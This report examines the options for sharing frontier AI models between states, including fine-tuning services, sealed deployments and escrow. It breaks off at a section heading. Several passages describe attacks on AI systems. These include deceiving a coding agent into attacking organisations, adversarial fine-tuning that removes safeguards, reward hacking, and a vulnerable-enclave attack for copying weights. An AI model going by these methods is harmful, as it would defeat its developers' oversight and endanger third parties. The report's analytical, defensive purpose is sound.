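# Sharing frontier AI between states: the options between API access and raw compute

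## What lies between an API and raw compute?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and firms in the United States and China make nearly all of them. The two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power used to develop and run these models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of AI export controls (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Almost every other state that wants frontier AI has to get it from someone else.

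A state can use frontier AI with another state's help in two familiar ways. With API access, its agencies and firms send requests over a network to a model that runs on the supplier's computers (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls on another). With raw compute, it receives AI chips, or rented time on them, and trains or runs its own models. Raw compute gives the recipient the control that the supplier keeps under API access, along with nearly all of the work.

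Between API access and raw compute, a supplier has several options. It can adapt its model to the recipient's data without handing the model over, or ship the model inside a machine that the recipient cannot open. It can also deposit a copy with a third party, or give away a smaller model that imitates the original. These options differ in what the recipient can do and change, how far dangerous capabilities might spread, and whether the supplier can later take back what it shared.

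### Weights, training and inference

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. During training, computers run a huge body of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. The largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to some 128 million books, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

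Training is the expensive part. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million, and both models are now old. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the cost of a final frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

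Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It also needs chips, and models often do better at mathematics and reasoning with more computing per question, but it costs far less than training a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can build domestic inference capacity for sensitive government work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, costs single-digit millions per model for a purpose such as supporting a national language.

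So it matters a great deal who has the weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission, fine-tune it, and train its safeguards away. The weights can't be used without chips to run them on, and a state that has only chips would still need a long time to develop a model of its own.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which lets a state run these open-weight models without going through the supplier. Kimi K3 is among the strongest. When the British and American government testing institutes examined its hacking abilities in July 2026, it scored 32 per cent on a test of writing working attacks against a browser component. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in about twenty. (The testers had switched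 off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.) A state that relies on open weights therefore gets a capable system that no foreign government can switch off, but one that is clearly weaker on this measure. It also depends on developers continuing to publish. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, because governments may restrict how weights are distributed.

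### The two ends of the range

A supplier can control how customers use a model by offering it through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how developers might deploy AI safely, describes OpenAI's rules. The company considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It wanted to keep developers from building open-ended chatbots, but would probably have allowed one that answered only questions about mathematics. OpenAI could enforce these rules because every request reached its own machines. It could monitor traffic, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, change the rules, or withdraw a capability that proved dangerous.

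API access is cheap and quick for the recipient, and the model is usually the supplier's newest. Its weakness is political, because the firm, and any government with authority over it, can cut off the recipient or read what passes through the API. Woodward and Rogoyski call these the chokepoint and panopticon effects, terms that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use for the powers of a state at the hub of a network. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, according to Brookings. The controls were later lifted, but the Commerce Department kept the power to revoke access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

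With raw compute, the recipient can train a new model, fine-tune an existing one or run an application without anyone reviewing its requests. But Dennis and colleagues are cautious about the value of chips alone, because a training run also needs people, data and know-how. Top AI researchers can earn over a million dollars a year, and reportedly only a fifth of those who trained in India were still there in 2022. Good data is also scarce, and developers increasingly fill the gap with text generated by powerful models, which helps those who already have such models.

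A determined state could still make some progress on its own. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so matching last year's model takes less and less computing, though the state would still be behind the frontier. States could also combine their resources, as proposed in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site about countries outside the US–China duopoly.

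"Raw compute" can also mean either chips in the recipient's own building, which are hard to take back, or time on a cloud provider's chips. Dennis and colleagues observe that the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access. A state that trains its model in the cloud therefore replaces its dependence on an API with dependence on a cloud provider.

### Why a compute cap makes the choice pressing

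A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that a state or firm may use for training AI. No such agreement between states is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft of one, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and require any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities.

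Existing models would stay in use under this draft. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit. Countries whose firms had trained such models before the agreement would keep them, but a latecomer could not lawfully repeat the run. Progress in algorithms would normally close a fourfold gap in about fifteen months, because the operations needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year. But the draft is meant to slow that progress. A state that signs without a frontier model of its own gives up the most obvious way of getting one, and it will want to know what it receives in return.

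Scher and colleagues suggest security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Dennis and colleagues discuss the same kind of trade as a "grand bargain" modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the risks of its spread. They reason that a state assured of a share in the benefits has less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to compete. However, they also report that in some formal models of such races, sharing the technology itself narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a follower that now has a chance of winning may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

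The objection is strongest for raw compute, because chips are what a cap limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates how much notice a state should give before leaving such an agreement. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. He settles on four months, which is about how long the fastest construction so far has taken. By the same reasoning, a member that had received a finished data centre as its reward for signing could break out in less than four months.

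API access has the opposite fault, because the supplier can withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could break their promises, which might leave a country that had planned around the shared benefits worse off than if it had never received them. The June suspension makes this warning hard to dismiss. A signatory therefore has reason to want something that nobody can take back, while its supplier has reason to keep the power to withdraw it. The intermediate options are attempts to find terms that both could accept. Bargaining over access has begun even without a cap. In June 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported talks about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American systems.

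### From structured access to benefit sharing

The vocabulary for these arrangements grew out of a debate about publishing AI models. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that generates its text. Shevlane thought both methods were crude. DialoGPT was unusable without the missing code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

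Shevlane's own suggestion, which he called structured access, treats a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. A developer can give others limited use of the tool while keeping the file. Structured access has two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane considered the cloud the natural place to apply both. He also discussed putting copies on the user's own hardware, with encrypted weights and the key on a trusted chip, but thought this would be difficult.

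He also addressed the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He answered that governments can regulate the developers, and that open release would not distribute power anyway, because it leaves each user free to do as they like but gives them no say over what others do. This answer is fair within one country but much weaker between countries, because a government that depends on a foreign developer has no shared legislature through which to regulate it.

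Later authors filled in the space that Shevlane had opened. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what outside safety researchers need from a closed model and sorted the possibilities into five categories:

- sampling, or sending prompts and reading the answers, perhaps with the probabilities behind each word;
- fine-tuning;
- inspecting the model's internals, including the weights;
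- modifying those internals directly;
- "meta" access to surrounding material such as training data or earlier snapshots of the model.

They concluded from published papers and interviews that sampling is enough for many current tests of what a model can do, but that research into how it works inside often requires inspecting and modifying it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, also considered who receives access. They divided an access decision into three components: the part of the model, the style of access to it, and the group that receives it. In a companion paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) urged companies to commit in advance to the conditions under which they would grant or revoke each style of access.

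The recipients in this literature are mostly researchers and evaluators, including in newer work such as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Dennis and colleagues extended the discussion to states. They divide international benefit sharing into three categories: the resources for developing AI (compute, data, talent, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Clare, Manning and Dennis describe the trade-offs in a short summary under the same title. Sharing resources helps most when a country wants its own AI industry, but it raises concerns that dangerous technology will spread. Access is easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Money is the most flexible but may do little to give a country a say in how AI develops.

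The GovAI report lists applications, APIs and publicly available weights as forms of access to finished systems. This list leaves a wide gap between a model that the supplier runs and one that anyone can download.

### Four options in the gap

A fine-tuning service lets a customer adapt a model while the supplier keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, the supplier trains the model further on them using its own computers, and the customer then sends requests to the adapted version. Shevlane imagined the supplier vetting each proposed change for safety.

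In a sealed deployment, the model runs on a machine at the recipient's site that is built so that the recipient cannot read or copy the weights. The model usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of the computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware usually also provides attestation, a signed proof of what software it is running. The machine may also be air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network.

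In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the model's weights and releases them to the recipient only on stated conditions, which might include the supplier cutting off service in breach of the agreement. This is meant to make the supplier's promise of service easier to believe.

A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The supplier can keep the original and give the recipient permanent ownership of the smaller model, which is usually less capable.

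### Four measures

Autonomy here means how far the recipient can run the model, and decide on its use, without the supplier's continuing consent. This is narrower than what Dennis and colleagues call "technological self-determination", a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, "without undue external influence or control". Most states cannot get complete autonomy even with raw compute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that countries building data centres to escape American cloud firms mostly shift their dependence to another layer of American technology.

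The ability to customise is how much the recipient can change the model's behaviour. Bucknall and Trager's categories can be roughly ordered from least to most customisable. A user who can only sample from the model has to steer it with instructions. Supervised fine-tuning lets the user train the model on examples, and fine-tuning with a custom objective or reinforcement learning lets the user decide what counts as a good answer. At the highest level, the user can edit the weights directly.

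Proliferation risk is the chance that dangerous capabilities reach parties not meant to have them. API access does not eliminate it. In 2025 a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, after falsely presenting the work to the model as defensive testing. Anthropic detected the campaign, but with a copy of the weights the group could have worked unobserved and passed the copy on.

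Revocability is the supplier's ability to end access after granting it. It depends largely on Shevlane's distinction between lending a tool and sharing information, because a developer can stop lending a tool but cannot take information back. Kembery and colleagues therefore suggest that developers explore reversible ways to offer more access, such as fine-tuning APIs, before making weights downloadable.

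A supplier worried about misuse sees revocability as a safety feature, but a recipient sees it as a threat to every system built on the model. Dennis and colleagues similarly say that leverage in general looks like a cost to those who want self-determination but may look like a benefit to those with geopolitical aims.

Kembery and colleagues caution against assuming that all four measures rise or fall together as the options go from closed to open, since more access need not bring a matching increase in possible uses. A sealed machine, for example, may keep working when the network is down even though its host cannot change anything on it. One form of access can also lead to another. A customer who collects enough answers from an API can train its own model on them and so obtain a distilled model that the supplier never agreed to provide.

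## How much can a recipient change a model through a fine-tuning service?

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour more easily than its capabilities. With a fine-tuning service, a ministry could get a foreign model to write in its official style, fill in its forms, or improve at a specialised task such as sorting customs declarations. The depth of the change depends on the training method and how early in the model's training the customer can intervene. The supplier nearly always keeps the weights and runs the finished model, so the customer can use it only as long as the supplier offers it. OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026.

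### Training on examples

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, needs a file of example pairs, each with a request and the answer the model should give. Microsoft (2026), which sells fine-tuning on its Foundry platform, gives the example of a request for the capital of France paired with the answer "Paris". The supplier's computers run each request through the model, compare its predictions with the customer's answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. They usually go through the whole file several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

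Google Cloud lists classification, summarising, answering questions from a given passage, and chat among the tasks that benefit from fine-tuning. Microsoft recommends supervised fine-tuning or better instructions to customers who want a different tone or format. Some customers tune a model to save money. Microsoft says the document-signing company Docusign cut its cost per document by more than half and doubled the speed this way.

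Teaching a model a new language is harder. A few thousand pairs can teach it to answer properly in a language it already reads, but they contain far too little text to teach it a language that was almost absent from its original training.

The training itself can be very cheap. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to tune GPT-4o-mini, one of its small models, for five epochs on about 14,600 question-and-answer pairs. A second set with the same number of shorter pairs cost $17.42. Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that supporting a national language would cost single-digit millions of dollars, so most of that presumably goes on larger models, staff, and collecting and checking the text.

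### Training against a grader

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and the model learns by trial and error to score well. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the platform samples several answers from the model to a prompt in the customer's file, and the grader gives each one a number. The platform then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This continues until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

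OpenAI's worked example is an imaginary company that wants a model to fill in security questionnaires. Every answer needs a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation based on the company's written policy. The grader has two parts. One checks the verdict against the correct one and gives 1 or 0. The other is a second AI model, which marks the explanation from 0 to 1 on a written scale. The total is

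score = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation,

so an answer with the right verdict and a mostly correct explanation, worth 0.75 on the scale, gets 0.875.

This suits work in which experts agree on what a good answer looks like but would struggle to write out thousands of them. Microsoft recommends it for choosing and using software tools correctly, enforcing rules, and extracting structured data, and advises against it for style or tone. Customers can start with 10 to 100 examples. A poor grader can ruin the result, and Microsoft warns of "reward hacking", in which the model scores well without doing the task, for instance by calling the wrong tool in a format that passes the check.

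The grader is the more interesting of the two for a state, because a tax authority could write its own reading of the tax code into a grader and have the model trained towards it, regardless of the supplier's view of the code. However, the choice of models has been narrow. OpenAI supported reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025.

### Low-rank adapters

Both methods can change every weight in the model, but many services change only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). The weights of a language model are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. The adapter leaves all of them as they are and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

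*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, but together they contain only 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. Training adjusts only these numbers. The customer or the service chooses the adapter's rank, which is 16 in this example.

When the model is running, a list *x* of 8,192 numbers arrives at this matrix, and the output is *W′x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). *A* reduces the list to 16 numbers, *B* expands those back to 8,192, and the result is added to *Wx*, the original matrix's output. Everything the tuning changes here has to pass through those 16 numbers. They are plenty for changing the model's manner or teaching it a narrow skill, but can be too few for teaching it a large body of new material.

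The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* suggests ranks of 8 to 16 for reinforcement learning and small example sets, and 64 or 128 for large example sets. It also repeats a rule of thumb that the adapter should have at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the training answers. For a model with 200 matrices of the size above, a rank-16 adapter would have about 52 million numbers, so by this rule it could absorb about as many tokens of answers. That is enough for a great many example answers from a civil service, but a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model.

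Opinions differ on how much quality is lost by training an adapter instead of fine-tuning the full model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that full fine-tuning can achieve higher quality, while adapters are cheaper and need less data. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that sells adapter training, believes that adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially in reinforcement learning. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its claim is limited enough to be compatible with Google's.

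Adapters also affect who controls the fine-tuned model. An adapter is a small file, often tens of megabytes, that contains only what the customer's training added and is useless without the exact model it was trained on. Google Cloud describes the output of a tuning job as the newly learned numbers combined with the original model. A closed supplier could therefore give a customer the adapter without giving away much, and the customer still could not run it elsewhere.

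### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

A developer trains a model in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text comes first, then mid-training on more selected material, then post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Ordinary fine-tuning begins after the last stage. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, a December 2025 announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that this is too late for specialised knowledge, because the customer is adding to a model that is already finished and hard to steer.

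Nova Forge lets customers start from a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint of Nova, Amazon's family of models. Customers could already continue training a model on their own documents, but a model trained only on new material tends to lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nova Forge therefore also lets customers mix their data with Amazon's curated training data at every stage. AWS says this significantly reduces forgetting, but it published no figures with the announcement.

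The service also gives customers more control over reinforcement learning by letting them run the grader in their own environment. A drug company might use chemistry software to score proposed molecules, and a robotics firm might use a simulator that penalises collisions. Customers can also adjust the safety and content-moderation settings. Subscribers get new Nova models before general release, according to AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*.

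Of the methods offered on closed models, this one probably helps a state with a small language the most. An early checkpoint can be trained on a large amount of text before the model learns to converse, and the mixing protects what the model already knows. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* lists Nomura Research Institute, Sony and Reddit among the early customers, but no governments.

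Amazon advertises Nova Forge as a way to "build your own frontier models", but the finished model stays on Amazon's computers. The customer trains it on Amazon's infrastructure and then imports it into Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, where it is private to the customer. The underlying Nova family has also proved risky to rely on for the long term. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that in July 2026 Amazon stopped developing most Nova models, including the high-end Premier and Omni, and moved its resources to a single new model. Li Jia (2026) wrote for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that Amazon continued to maintain Nova Forge, but that several employees were unsure where the Nova line was heading.

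### Writing the training loop and keeping the result

Thinking Machines Lab gives its customers more freedom than any of the services above. Its service, launched in October 2025 and described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, leaves the design of the training to the customer. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends four kinds of command to the company's chips:

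- generate answers from the current model;
- work out how each trained number should change to reduce the error;
- apply those changes;
- save the state of the training.

The customer also defines the error that training reduces, so it can use training methods the company did not anticipate. Tinker trains only adapters, on open-weight models ranging from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. After training, the customer can download the trained weights and run them elsewhere.

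Downloading the adapter is valuable because the base model is public. The customer can combine the two and run them in its own data centre or with another cloud provider. If Thinking Machines Lab closed Tinker, its customers would lose a convenient place to train but could still run their existing models. They would need substantial hardware to do so. Inkling, an open-weight model the company released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), and at two bytes per parameter it takes up almost two terabytes.

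Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that some customers have trained models that beat frontier models at particular tasks, including financial judgement and hardware design. The vendor selected these successes, and the tasks are narrow. The article's test scores for a small model are a more useful measure of what training can do. A seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family scored 42.9 per cent on a test of tool use before training, 63.2 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and 70.6 per cent with a newer method in which expert examples guide the model's learning from its own answers.

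A recipient that tunes an open model gives up some general ability. Thinking Machines Lab described its model Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" (quoted on the software developer Willison's blog). In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model (Amazon, 2026). On software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It did better than the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Opus 4.8 (40.8).

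However, for a recipient that wants to change the model, the relevant comparison is with the closed models it could tune. At OpenAI, these date from 2024 and the spring of 2025, so they are much older than the ones Ergo beat. A recipient that insists on customising can now choose an open model without giving up a stronger closed one that it could have tuned. It does give up the untuned frontier model, which may do the job better with only careful instructions.

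### How long a tuned model lasts

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it shut out existing customers that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base models, according to OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns.

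OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, along with customers' tuned versions of them. A customer that trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for eight days. OpenAI gave only three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to keep using their tuned models after the shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

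OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for these models. But the software company Tessl reports that OpenAI will add no new models to the tuning service, so customers cannot repeat their training on Luna. One customer asked in a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money and computing spent on a tuned model had been wasted. Much of it had been if the customer wanted to stay with OpenAI, but the customer still owns the training examples and the grader and can reuse them on another supplier's model or an open one. A state that buys fine-tuning should therefore keep its own copies of both.

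Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, lets customers use tuned models for longer than OpenAI does. It announced separate end dates for training and for use. Microsoft says tuned versions of GPT-4o can run on its cloud until 31 March 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after training ends. Training on GPT-4.1 ends when the base model retires, which Microsoft's June 2026 schedule put at 14 October 2026, so the tuned versions could run until October 2027, nine months longer than at OpenAI. After a tuned version is retired, every request to it returns an error code meaning "gone". In April 2026 Microsoft also let customers train o4-mini from thirteen cloud regions, including ones in France, Poland and Norway, and it offers tuning of open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.3.

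Google's customers have had a similar problem. In 2025 Google let customers tune several Gemini 2.5 models. One customer, who ran a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned that Google planned to shut the model down on 17 June 2026. No Gemini 3 model was open to tuning at the time, and the customer asked on Google's developer forum when one would be (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Google also tunes open models, including Llama 3.1.

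Anthropic's position is harder to establish. In 2024 it let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Amazon Bedrock. After OpenAI's announcement in May 2026, Tessl wrote that companies could still fine-tune Claude there, but did not name a model. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), however, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the makers of closed models that other companies cannot fine-tune. That is too strong as a general rule, because customers are still tuning OpenAI's older models, but it is close to true for the newest closed models.

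These companies were retiring old products, not acting against a foreign government, but a recipient state would still have lost its tuned model. A contract that protects the recipient only against sanctions or export controls would not help, because this kind of loss requires no political decision. The recipient would need the supplier to promise either to keep the base model in service for a fixed number of years or to repeat the tuning on the successor at its own expense. A government with enough bargaining power might get such terms. It might also get tuning on a newer model, since OpenAI's published timetable covers the self-serve product and the company would still be technically able to tune any model it owns.

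### What ordinary tuning does to safety training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested this in June 2025 for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two widely used sets of general questions and answers with no safety-related content, repeating every run five times with different random starting points. They then gave each model 440 requests it should refuse, on topics including hate speech, crime and bad professional advice, and counted how often it complied.

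Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied by chance. A Llama model tuned for four epochs on one of the sets might comply with 73 or 82 per cent of the requests, depending only on the random seed. A supplier that tests a tuned model once can therefore misjudge it.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written. Fine-tuning then weakened the safeguards far less. The damage seems to come mainly from material that is new to the model, but adding new material is the purpose of fine-tuning.

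Tuning through a closed service gave the opposite result. After the same training at OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests than before. Fraser and colleagues took this as a sign that OpenAI had added protections, but could not tell from the outside whether these acted during the training or when the model answered. The difference matters to a recipient that hopes to run the tuned model on its own computers, because protections applied when the model answers would stay on the supplier's.

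The supplier's usage rules also still apply. During the experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of ten test questions about promoting political beliefs. The researchers could not resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped the questions. A government that tunes a model for its own public communications could be flagged under the same rule and would have to dispute it with the company's enforcement team.

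### Checking for misuse

Researchers have shown that customers can misuse fine-tuning services to remove a closed model's safeguards. The supplier keeps the weights, so it can shut down such a model, but only after detecting the misuse. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI model could detect it before a tuned model goes into use.

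The researchers prepared thirteen tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight malicious and five benign. All eight malicious versions had passed the existing defences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 audited each version and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. It had tools for reading the training data, questioning the model before and after tuning, running a standard test of harmful requests, and writing code. The researchers repeated the audit twenty times for each model with each combination of tools, more than 1,400 audits in all.

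With all its tools, the auditor raised correct alarms in 90 of 160 audits of malicious cases (56.2 per cent) and a false alarm in one of 100 audits of benign ones. It detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But the result depends heavily on how many false alarms a supplier will accept. When the researchers allowed none, detection fell to 6.2 per cent with the full set of tools, while a smaller set caught 45.3 per cent. In another arrangement, a second auditor reviewed the findings of ten separate audits and caught 49.4 per cent with no false alarms. Egler and colleagues concede that attackers could still often get past such a system.

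Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a burden for a service open to everyone. If one tuning job in a thousand were malicious, the auditor would catch 56 of the 100 malicious jobs in every 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in nineteen would be real. A supplier with a few dozen government customers has a much easier task, because its staff can investigate every alarm and already know who the customer is.

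Some of the false alarms involved uses that a state might well want. One of the benign models was tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and it occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither very helpful nor very coherent. The auditor correctly found that the safeguards had weakened but wrongly inferred malicious intent. A government tuning a model for a minority language should expect similar false alarms, and the supplier will need a way to repair the model without rejecting the job.

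The audits also reduce the recipient's confidentiality. Reading the training data was among the auditor's most useful tools. With the data alone, it caught 23.1 per cent of the malicious cases at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, compared with 1.4 per cent when it could only question the two models. A recipient that wants to train on tax files or diplomatic cables will not want the supplier, or the supplier's AI, to read them. Tuning inside a trusted execution environment could keep such files private, but the supplier would lose this evidence of misuse unless the auditor also ran inside the environment.

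## How does a sealed machine keep the weights from the people who house it?

The host of a sealed machine has the weights in its building, but only in encrypted form. The machine decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, and it gets the decryption key only after the hardware proves that it is running software the supplier approved.

The weights have to be decrypted somewhere, because running a model means multiplying by them billions of times for every word. Methods exist for calculating with numbers while they stay encrypted, but they are still far too slow for large models. A sealed machine therefore has to keep the decrypted weights where the host cannot reach them.

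### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the maker of Claude, explains how to build such a place. The design suits a rented cloud server as well as a machine on a customer's premises, and it works in six steps:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights with a data key, *d*. It then encrypts *d* with a second key, *k*, which stays on a key server. The host can store the encrypted weights and the encrypted *d* on ordinary disks.
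2. The host switches the machine on. A small program called the loader starts inside the trusted execution environment, and the hardware takes a fingerprint of all the software that has started.
3. The hardware signs an attestation. This contains the fingerprint and a new public key, whose private half never leaves the environment.
4. The machine sends the attestation and the encrypted *d* to the key server. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the supplier has approved. If both are in order, it recovers *d* using *k*, encrypts it again with the new public key and sends it back.
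5. The loader, which alone has the private half, recovers *d* and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
6. Users send in requests, the model works out the answers inside the protected memory, and only the answers come out.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. The hardware begins with a known value and updates it as each piece of software starts:

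new value = hash(old value, next piece of software)

The final value depends on every piece and on their order. If the host slipped in an altered operating system that copied the weights out of memory, the final value would be different and the key server would refuse to release the key. The host can't fake the right value either, because the signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the hardware. But anyone who stole that secret could forge attestations.

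AI chips complicate the design because they are separate from the main processor, and the weights have to travel between the two. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have their own protected mode, so the weights can be sent to them encrypted. A chip without such a mode can be attached to the processor's protected environment, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

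Anthropic had not finished building its own version when the paper came out. In a summary of the work, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the company wrote that sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established. Until it was, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers for the physical security of the data centres. That is reasonable when the provider is a cloud company under contract, but much less so when the machine is in a foreign government's building and the host has the hardware to itself for years.

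### Where the key is kept

The key server can be in one of three places, and its location largely determines whether the supplier can still stop the model after delivery. The most convenient is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the machine. But anyone who took over the supplier's account there could rewrite the rules and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company might be able to as well.

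The supplier can instead run the key server on its own premises, which removes that risk but requires the sealed machine to have a network connection. This gives the supplier the most control over a machine abroad, because it can refuse the key the next time the machine starts. The supplier can also keep the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights.

The last option is to put the key server inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. A RAND report on protecting model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw on, in effect requires this for models so dangerous that states might try to steal them. This design also suits a machine with no outside connection, but it is harder to build because some of these environments cannot store anything permanently. One workaround is to hold the key in the protected memory of a machine that is always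 on, but a power cut then destroys the key.

In the first two arrangements, the supplier consents when the machine starts. A machine that already has the key can keep running until someone restarts it, unless the supplier has added a further check, as in Google's connected version of Gemini.

The supplier also has to keep its list of approved software up to date. If a researcher finds a flaw in an old version of the loader and the key server still accepts that version, the host can install it, obtain the key in the normal way and use the flaw to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack (an enclave is another name for a trusted execution environment). The host can also copy the encrypted weights and keep them in case someone breaks the encryption later.

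### What the recipient can check

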